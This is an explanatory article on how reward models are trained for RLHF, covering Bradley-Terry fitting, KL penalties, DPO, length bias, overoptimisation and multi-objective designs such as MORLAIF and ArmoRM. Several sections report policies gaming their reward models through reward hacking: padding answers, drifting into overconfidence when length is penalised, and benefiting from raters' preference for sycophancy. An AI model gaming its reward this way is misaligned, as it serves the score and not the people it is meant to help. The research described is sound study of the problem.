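# Multi-objective reward models and iterative preference learning

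## How a reward model is learned from human comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which estimates how good people would find the response. Developers use reward models to train language models in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The procedure exists because a language model first learns to predict text rather than to serve the person who types a request, and for many requests nobody can write a formula for what would serve that person. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the method, gives the example of a user who wants a funny reply. RLHF learns a substitute for the formula from people's choices. It assumes that a function from outputs to numbers can express what users want, and that a neural network can approximate that function.

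The best-known version comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which OpenAI researchers turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced the starting policy (a policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt). The policy then generated several answers to each prompt, contractors ranked them, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the policy answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody judges individual answers in this stage, so the policy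 also learns the reward model's mistakes. Even so, contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Contractors rank answers rather than score each one out of ten because absolute scores proved hard to give consistently. In early experiments, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to make fine distinctions this way, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Comparisons are noisy too. Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual range at 60 to 75%. A reward model therefore has to predict how often people will choose one response over another.

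### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to connect rewards to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

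The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose two answers have rewards 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and $\sigma(1.5)\approx 0.82$, so the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer in about 82% of comparisons. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

Fitting the reward model means choosing the network's parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For a preference pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, training minimises

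$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

In the example, if the person chose the answer with reward 2.0, the loss on that pair is $-\log 0.82\approx 0.20$. If the person chose the other answer, the loss is $-\log 0.18\approx 1.70$, which produces a much stronger update that moves the two rewards towards each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences.

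The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They trained on all the pairs from one prompt together because shuffling pairs from different prompts into one dataset made the reward model overfit. Reward models trained this way predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by contractors held out of the training data. That is close to how often people agree with each other.

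### What comparisons leave undetermined

The loss contains only differences of rewards. Add to the reward any quantity $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt and not on the response, and it cancels:

$$\big(r(x,y_1)+b(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_2)+b(x)\big)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 fit the data exactly as well as 2.0 and 0.5, and the shift can be $+10$ on one prompt and $-7$ on the next, so raw scores are not comparable across prompts. If a reward model gives 3.1 to an essay about Rome and 1.4 to a piece of code, the training data do not show that the essay is the better response. The comparisons also do not justify a rule such as "discard everything below 1.0". Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero, but this fixes one constant for the whole dataset and leaves the offsets between prompts unchanged.

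The limitation comes from how people collect comparisons, not from the Bradley-Terry formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require both responses to answer the same prompt, and argues that comparisons across prompts can improve label quality. Enough of these comparisons would determine the prompts' offsets relative to one another, but ordinary preference datasets contain none.

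### Training the policy against the reward

Maximising the reward alone would send the policy wherever the reward model happens to give high scores, including to text unlike anything people ever compared. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's distribution $\pi$ away from that of its starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

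The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty discourages the policy from departing from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty early on. Their reasons included keeping the policy's outputs varied and keeping the policy inside the range where the reward model is valid.

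This problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the starting model, with rewards 2.0 and 0.5, the optimal policy produces the better one 82% of the time with $\beta=1$ and about 95% with $\beta=0.5$.

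A shift $b(x)$ in the reward multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when dividing by $Z(x)$, so the optimal policy does not depend on it. The scale of the reward does affect the policy, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual test of a reward model, measures only the ranking.

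In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible response. PPO sidesteps the problem by sampling responses and improving the policy step by step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to dispense with both the sampling and the separate reward model. Take the logarithm of the solution above and rearrange it, so that the reward stands on the left:

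$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. It is a prompt-dependent constant of exactly the kind that the Bradley-Terry model ignores, so it cancels when the expression goes into the formula for preferences. What remains is a loss in which the only unknown is the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

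This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair incorrectly. On a Reddit summarisation task judged by GPT-4, DPO summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. DPO still contains a reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which, like a reward model's score, is a single number per response with no explanation.

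### What one number conceals

In the earlier example, the answer with reward 2.0 may be more accurate, more polite or simply longer than the one with reward 0.5, and the scores would be the same in each case. The scores also don't show how labellers settled conflicts between such qualities. For example, helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness when a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about those. The reward model was trained on the first ordering. Nobody can identify that ordering from a score, and reversing it requires new labels.

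The best-documented example of a hidden cause is length bias, the tendency of a reward model to score longer responses higher regardless of their quality. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained policies with PPO on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of human judgements on long answers to questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230, and the average reward rose by 0.82. When rewards were compared only between answers of similar length, grouped into bins 20 tokens wide, the gain shrank to 0.02, or 2% of the total. The effect was weaker on the other datasets. The share of the gain that was independent of length was 27% on synthetic conversations and 53% on technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit before training.

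Singhal and colleagues also discarded the learned reward and trained a policy on a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, this policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favour length. But length alone cannot explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, although those answers were longer on average than the length-only policy's. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive padding, so that the policy had to fill the space with more descriptive text. A longer answer can also be a better one. Someone watching the reward rise, as it did in the WebGPT run, cannot tell which of these things is happening.

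Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score in ways that people would not endorse. Padding an answer is a mild example. Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled pairs of responses, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers optimised against the smaller models while tracking the score from the large one. That score rose at first and then fell. One way they optimised was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Here the large model's score followed the curve

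$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d=a/2b$, and by $d=a/b$ all the improvement has gone. More training data and larger reward models gave better results. Since the "true" quality was itself a network's output, the experiment measures how two reward models come apart under pressure, and the constants need not carry over to people.

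The KL penalty, the obvious way to limit overoptimisation, worked much like stopping training early in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At a given distance from the starting model, true quality was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues repeated the set-up with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. A strong penalty prevented overoptimisation of a single reward model but significantly reduced final quality. When they trained five reward models and used the lowest of the five scores, a penalty twenty times weaker was enough, with no notable loss of quality.

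Developers have tried for years to remove reward models' bias towards longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard benchmark, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of ordinary length, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. An unbiased reward model should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded, but none of the five did. An older model favoured the padded answers, as expected, while several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data against verbosity, tended to score short wrong answers above long correct ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and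 bold text as other features that can raise a score.

Lamparth and colleagues found a less visible side effect of penalizing length. They trained a small Llama model against a current reward model and deducted a penalty for every hundred tokens. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while its multiple-choice scores stayed level. Neither change appeared without the length penalty, so the penalty caused them. They explain that surface features such as length and confident tone are correlated, and that penalizing one pushes the policy to rely more on another to score highly. They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful repair from this kind of substitution, so one has to examine what the newly trained policy writes.

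### Three aims

Researchers have tried to improve on a single, fixed reward score. One aim is to let people see which qualities produced a score. Another is to let them change the priorities behind it without paying for new labels, so that a hospital could give safety more weight relative to helpfulness than a novelist would.

The remaining aim is to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. The reward model is trained on responses from one policy, then scores responses from another that differs more with each update. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite a training run at the AI company Anthropic in which the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model came to average more than $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. Comparisons of the starting model's responses are poor evidence about text it would so rarely produce,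 so developers collect new comparisons in rounds as training proceeds.

A method may achieve one of these properties without the others. If a developer gathers fresh comparisons every week and refits a one-number Bradley-Terry model, the reward keeps up with the policy, but people can't see the reasons for a score. ArmoRM is a reward model that scores named objectives and uses a small gating network to weight them according to the prompt. People can read those scores and weights, but nothing in the design updates the model when the policy changes. A reward model might also let users set any weights they like while its "helpfulness" score mostly tracks length, so that the priorities are adjustable but the label is wrong. A developer can check for this by changing the named quality in a response, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the score changes as the label implies.

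## Scoring a response on several objectives

A multi-objective reward model replaces the single score with a reward vector, which has one entry for each objective (an objective is one named quality, such as helpfulness or safety):

$$\mathbf r(x,y)=\big(r_1(x,y),\;r_2(x,y),\;\dots,\;r_k(x,y)\big).$$

Training a policy still requires one number per response, so the developer also chooses a scalarisation, the rule that combines the $k$ scores into one. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, $R(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)$. If a response scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, equal weights of 0.5 give a total of 3.0, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give 2.4.

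### Why overall comparisons cannot supply the parts

It would be convenient to learn the scores and the weights from ordinary preference pairs. People who choose between two answers presumably weigh helpfulness against safety as they do so, and one might hope to work back from enough choices to the qualities behind them. But under the Bradley-Terry model the choices depend only on differences in the total $R$, and many vectors and weights give the same total. Doubling $r_1$ and halving $w_1$ changes nothing. Neither does moving a quantity from one objective to another. Take equal weights, add a term $\ell$ that grows with the response's length to the helpfulness score, and subtract it from the safety score:

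$$\tfrac12\,(r_{\text{help}}+\ell)+\tfrac12\,(r_{\text{safe}}-\ell)=\tfrac12\,r_{\text{help}}+\tfrac12\,r_{\text{safe}}.$$

Both versions give every response the same total, so they fit any set of comparisons equally well, although in one of them "helpfulness" partly measures length. In general, for any invertible $k\times k$ matrix $M$, the scores $M\mathbf r$ with weights $M^{-\top}\mathbf w$ have the same total as $\mathbf r$ with $\mathbf w$, so more comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. A model whose only objective is $R$ fits equally well.

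To score a response on several objectives, developers need labels for each objective. They can collect ratings of each response on every objective and train a network to predict them. They can also collect comparisons of pairs of responses on one principle at a time and train a preference model for each principle. A third option is to collect different kinds of feedback and train a separate reward model on each kind.

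### Separate models for separate kinds of feedback

In Fine-Grained RLHF, Wu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark three types of fault in long answers to questions: irrelevant or repetitive passages, false statements and missing information. They trained a separate reward model to detect each type. The policy received some of the rewards during the answer rather than at its end, so a false sentence lowered its reward at that sentence. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) counts 11,378 conversations in Wu and colleagues' dataset and gives its small size as a reason to look for cheaper labels.

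Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since a single model may do poorly on both. Training used the safety score when a prompt looked risky or that score was low, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

Using a separate network for each objective multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring. Later reward models, including ArmoRM and Nvidia's HelpSteer models, use one network that processes the response once and produces several scores.

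### Regression on absolute ratings

An absolute rating is a score for a single response on a fixed scale, such as 4 out of 5 for truthfulness. A language model without its output layer, written $f_\theta$, turns the prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers called features. A matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns turns the features into $k$ predicted ratings. If raters gave the response the ratings $\mathbf s=(s_1,\dots,s_k)$, training solves

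$$\min_{\theta,W}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\mathbf s)}\Big[\big\|W^{\top}f_\theta(x,y)-\mathbf s\big\|_2^2\Big]=\min_{\theta,W}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\mathbf s)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(w_i^{\top}f_\theta(x,y)-s_i\big)^2\Big],$$

where $w_i$ is now the $i$-th column of $W$. Suppose the network predicts 3.5 for helpfulness and 2.0 for safety, and the raters gave 4 and 1. The loss is $0.25+1=1.25$, and most of it comes from safety. Each column learns only from the ratings for its own objective, but all the objectives share the features.

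In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used this loss for ArmoRM because the common practice of converting ratings into preference pairs for Bradley-Terry training or DPO discards information. A pair with scores of 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair with scores of 2 and 3. The pairs also don't record absolute quality, so two poor answers rated 1 and 2 are labeled the same way as two good ones rated 4 and 5. Ratings also remove the prompt-dependent offset that comparisons leave undetermined, provided that raters use the scale consistently across prompts.

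Squared error suits numerical scales, but the same design works with yes-or-no labels. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) asked experts whether a peer reviewer's question took effort to answer, cited evidence from the paper, and was grounded in its content. They attached three small networks to a frozen language model, trained each to predict one of these labels, and counted the predicted yeses to get a reward from 0 to 3. On held-out labels, the networks were right 72% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-5 without training on the task. When people scored the same qualities separately for a policy trained on this reward, they found that 13% of its questions cited evidence, compared with 46% of human reviewers' questions.

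### UltraFeedback and HelpSteer

Regression needs many rated responses, and much of the public data comes from two families of datasets. For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and used GPT-4 to rate every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Truthfulness means agreement with the prompt and with known facts, and honesty means admitting uncertainty. They gave GPT-4 a written description of each score, showed it all four answers together, and required a reason for each rating.

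To check GPT-4 against people, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time and with the students' majority 68.6% of the time, while random choices would agree 33% of the time. The students agreed with one another 55 to 58% of the time, so GPT-4 agreed with a student about as often as another student did. A multi-objective model needs GPT-4's honesty rating to match what people would call honesty, but the test doesn't establish this because the students chose only the better answer overall.

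Cui and colleagues averaged the four ratings to train a reward model that outputs a single score. It predicted 71.0% of human choices across four datasets, compared with 69.9% for a version trained on GPT-4's overall scores. They suggest that judging aspects separately is more precise, but they also note that GPT-4 saw four answers at once when it rated aspects and only one when it gave overall scores, so the experiment cannot show which difference explains the improvement.

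Other researchers have since used the four ratings separately. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) presents a method for estimating whether a generated answer is correct, and sets a threshold for each objective. In one test, an answer counts as correct if its helpfulness and instruction-following ratings are both at least 4. In another, its honesty and truthfulness ratings must both be 5. With separate thresholds, a 5 on one objective can't make up for a 3 on another, as it could in an average.

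Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets use human raters. *HelpSteer* (2023) introduced five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. About 200 annotators took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses, and each response then had one rater. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues engaged about 1,000 annotators and required at least three ratings per response, on a scale from 0 to 4. The team clarified the guidelines during the work, kept the three ratings closest to each other, and discarded roughly half of all annotations. The remaining annotations cover 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

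HelpSteer2 measured agreement between annotators with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The table lists each attribute's agreement in HelpSteer2 and its correlation with helpfulness in both releases.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in final data | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
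|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, which means they share almost 90% of their variance, so a network can learn little from the ratings about how the two differ. Coherence ratings averaged 3.64 out of 4 because the models that wrote the responses were nearly always coherent, and raters disagreed about the remaining variation. The five outputs therefore provide fewer than five independent judgements. Verbosity was almost unrelated to helpfulness in HelpSteer2, but Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's objectives were highly correlated with verbosity, which makes the objectives' names less reliable as explanations of a score.

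Llama 3 70B, trained as a reward model on HelpSteer2, scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models rank the better of two responses higher. The same base model trained on the original HelpSteer scored 66.1%. HelpSteer2 had more raters per response, but also stronger responses and more conversational prompts, so the gain isn't due to the raters alone. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 ratings as targets for testing how well models can follow different mixes of the five attributes.

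HelpSteer2 excluded non-English prompts and prompts containing code because its annotators were not expected to be competent in other languages or coding. The later *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) offers human-annotated preference data across a range of tasks and languages.

### Do people compare better than they rate?

Researchers returned to preferences because many answers that a reader could rank get the same rating, such as a 3. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested this on the HelpSteer2 responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. After rating both answers to a prompt, annotators also chose the better one and marked how much better it was, from "slightly better" to "much better". When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Converting the old ratings into pairs does not recover these preferences, and reward models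 trained on converted pairs did comparatively poorly in early experiments.

The evidence that comparisons are more *reliable* is weaker. Agreement on the raw comparisons was 0.49, barely above the 0.47 for helpfulness ratings at the start of HelpSteer2. After filtering, it reached 0.88, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness, but one filtering step removed the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which were the hardest ones. Without that step, agreement was 0.84. The annotators had also rated both answers one after the other just before comparing them, so their ratings already involved some comparison.

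A comparison need not lose the size of the difference either, if annotators say how strong their preference is. Wang and colleagues coded the strength as $m=1$, 2 or 3 and multiplied the usual loss by it:

$$\mathcal L=-\,m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A pair labeled "much better" now produces three times the update of one labeled "slightly better". On RewardBench this loss scored 92.7%, compared with 91.5% for the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Regression on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0%, and regression on all five attributes scored 92.4%. Training first on the ratings and then on the comparisons scored highest, at 93.7%. With good data, the feedback format changes accuracy by a point or two. Predicting five scores rather than one lowers accuracy by about half a point, so a developer who wants a reward vector loses little accuracy by using ratings.

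### One preference model for each principle

Comparisons can also produce a vector of scores if each comparison concerns one principle. Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, tested this with a method he calls MORLAIF. A fine-tuned language model wrote pairs of responses to prompts from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each pair on one principle at a time and was instructed to ignore how good the responses were in other ways. The principles include factuality, toxicity, conciseness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Williams counts twelve, but his list has thirteen. He trained a preference model for each, mostly as a small set of extra weights on a shared network, combined their scores, and trained the policy on the result with PPO. The baseline used one preference model, trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's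 judgements under the broad principles of Anthropic's "constitution" for AI feedback.

Crowdworkers talked to two versions of Llama-2-7B side by side and, across 4,238 judgements, preferred the MORLAIF version by a large margin. When the preference models were built on GPT-2-medium, which has about a twentieth as many parameters as Llama-2-7B, the resulting policy performed about as well as the baseline. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the advantage over the baseline was largest when the policy was GPT-2-medium and shrank as the policies grew. Since the largest policy had 7 billion parameters, Williams warns that the benefit may be smaller for frontier models.

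A weighted sum of rewards is a single reward function, so in theory one network could represent everything that the separate models do. The gain from using separate models must therefore come from easier learning. Williams found that models predicted judgements on a single principle much more accurately than they predicted people's overall choices.

The separate scores also revealed a flaw in the human data. Williams set the weights by fitting a logistic regression to people's overall choices. Only the sycophancy principle received a negative weight, which meant that people had tended to choose the more sycophantic response. A developer can set that weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new labels. This change slightly lowers accuracy in predicting the human choices, which is expected if people favored flattery when making them.

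Williams compared seven scalarisation functions. They differ in how they combine scores, for example when response A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three principles and response B scores 0.6 on all three.

| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (equal weights) | $\sum_i w_iR_i$ | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Worst case | $\min_i R_i$ | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Soft worst case ($T=0.5$) | $\sum_i R_i\,e^{-R_i/T}\big/\sum_j e^{-R_j/T}$ | 0.33 | 0.60 |
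| Mean minus variance ($\lambda=1$) | $\bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2$ | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Lowest third | $Q_{1/3}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$ | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Median | $\mathrm{median}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$ | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | $\big(\prod_i R_i\big)^{1/k}$ | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The weighted sum and the median favour A, and the other five rules favour B. In the experiments, however, every rule produced a policy much better than the baseline, and the differences between rules were indistinguishable from noise. Williams ran this comparison of policies only on GPT-2-medium, with GPT-4 as judge. He also found fairly strong correlations between some of the principles, which may explain why the rules performed so similarly. If a response that does well on one principle usually does well on the others, cases like A are rare and the rules seldom disagree. The rules could still diverge on prompts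 where the principles conflict.

Most of these rules are also difficult to apply to models trained on comparisons, because each principle's scores have their own offset, which varies by prompt. The offsets don't affect how a weighted sum ranks responses to the same prompt, since they shift every total by the same amount. But they can affect which score is the minimum. For example, adding 5 to every factuality score on a prompt changes no comparisons, yet factuality may then never be the lowest score. A minimum is meaningful only if the scores share a zero point, which absolute ratings come closer to providing.

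### Letting people decline to choose

All the methods above name the objectives in advance. In *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, a 2025 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Bianconi tries to learn a vector of scores without asking about any objective by name. The person comparing two options can prefer either one, call them equally good, or call them incomparable, meaning that each is better in some respect. Incomparable pairs give a reason to use a vector, because two single scores are always either ordered or equal. Without such pairs, a single score can reproduce all the judgements, provided they are consistent.

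Labelling projects usually discard this information. HelpSteer2-Preference did not let annotators call two valid answers equally good, and it dropped the pairs on which their choices cancelled out. Some of those annotators may have disagreed because they weighted the same qualities differently.

Bianconi proves that no sensible model of the fourth label, "incomparable", has a convex loss. Let $\Delta$ be the vector of differences between two options on each objective. A sensible model should make "incomparable" almost certain when the differences are large and have opposite signs, and should give it zero probability when there is no difference. Suppose $\Delta$ moves in a straight line from a point where the first option is far better on objective 1 and far worse on objective 2, through zero, to the reverse case. The probability of "incomparable" falls from near 1 to 0 and then rises to near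 1 again, so the loss on an incomparable pair, $-\log P$, goes from near 0 to infinity and back. A convex function cannot rise above both of its endpoint values along a line, so the loss is not convex. An optimiser may therefore stop at a local minimum that is not the best solution, a risk that the Bradley-Terry model avoids when the reward is linear in fixed features. The result matters less for a reward model that trains a whole neural network, because its loss is already non-convex.

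Bianconi proposes three models. Two keep the sensible properties, at least approximately, but have a non-convex loss. One of these two makes "incomparable" more likely as the standard deviation of the differences in $\Delta$ grows. The third has a convex loss, but it learns the same values for every objective, so it effectively gives a single score.

Bianconi tested them on a simulated agent in a grid of 25 cells, with separate rewards for reaching a goal, staying out of the lower rows and avoiding obstacles. A simulated expert labelled all 44,850 pairs formed from 300 random paths. A Bradley-Terry model, which had to ignore the incomparable pairs, learned roughly the average of the three rewards. One of the non-convex models recovered recognisable versions of the separate rewards, and ten runs from different starting points ended close together. It needed a lot of data. Its F1 score, a measure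 of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.90 on the full set, 0.68 with 5,000 pairs and 0.31 with 500. He also gave the model the correct number of objectives and used an expert that followed the model's own formula. Neither condition would hold with human annotators comparing language-model responses, and someone would still have to inspect each recovered score to name it.

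## ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

To combine objectives in a weighted sum, Williams fitted one set of weights to people's choices and used it for every prompt. Meta switched between a safety model and a helpfulness model by a fixed rule. Wang and colleagues thought fixed weights were too rigid, because a request that could draw out dangerous instructions needs a large weight on safety and a request for help with algebra doesn't. Their Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM), released in June 2024, computes a new set of weights for each prompt.

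ArmoRM was also meant to let people see why a response scored well. If 40% of a score came from helpfulness and 60% from length, a developer could notice the length bias and reset the weights so that only helpfulness counted.

### Nineteen regressions on one frozen network

Wang and colleagues started with a reward model that Dong and colleagues had trained from Llama-3 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters, using the Bradley-Terry loss. They froze this network, called the backbone, and added a linear layer with 19 outputs, one per objective, which they fitted with the squared-error loss for absolute ratings. Because the backbone did not change during this training, they could compute its features once for every rated response, save them, and run an ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

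With the shared features frozen, the loss splits into 19 separate regressions, so honesty ratings don't affect how the model scores helpfulness. But each regression can use only the information already in the features, and the backbone was last trained to predict overall preferences. If its features combine accuracy and politeness into one general measure of quality, a linear layer cannot separate them.

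The ratings come from eight public datasets.

| Dataset | Rated responses | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | code complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safe or unsafe |
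| Prometheus | 200,000 | score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | rating by a language-model judge |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | more ratings for UltraFeedback's instruction-following |

Four of the 19 objectives don't name a specific quality: UltraFeedback's overall score, the Prometheus score, Capybara's overall quality and the OpenOrca judge's rating. When one of these has most of the weight, it explains little about a high score beyond the fact that the response was good.

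The datasets use different scales, so Wang and colleagues mapped every rating linearly to the range from 0 to 1 and counted "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. They kept similar objectives separate. For example, ArmoRM has two helpfulness scores because people rated HelpSteer's responses and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's, each under different instructions. Most responses have only a few of the 19 ratings, and the loss skips the missing ones. The safety score is therefore trained only on BeaverTails, so ArmoRM extrapolates from a dataset collected for another purpose when it scores the safety of Python code.

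### The gating network

The gating network is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Its input is $f(x)$, the backbone's features at the last token of the prompt. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so the response cannot affect these features, and the backbone computes them anyway on its way to scoring the response. The network's 19 outputs pass through a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum, so that the weights $g_i(x)$ are positive and add up to one. The final score is

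$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,r'_i(x,y),$$

where $r'_i$ is the score on objective $i$ after a correction for verbosity. Wang and colleagues describe this as a mixture of experts, a design in which a gate decides how much each of several components contributes. The "experts" here are the 19 columns of the linear layer.

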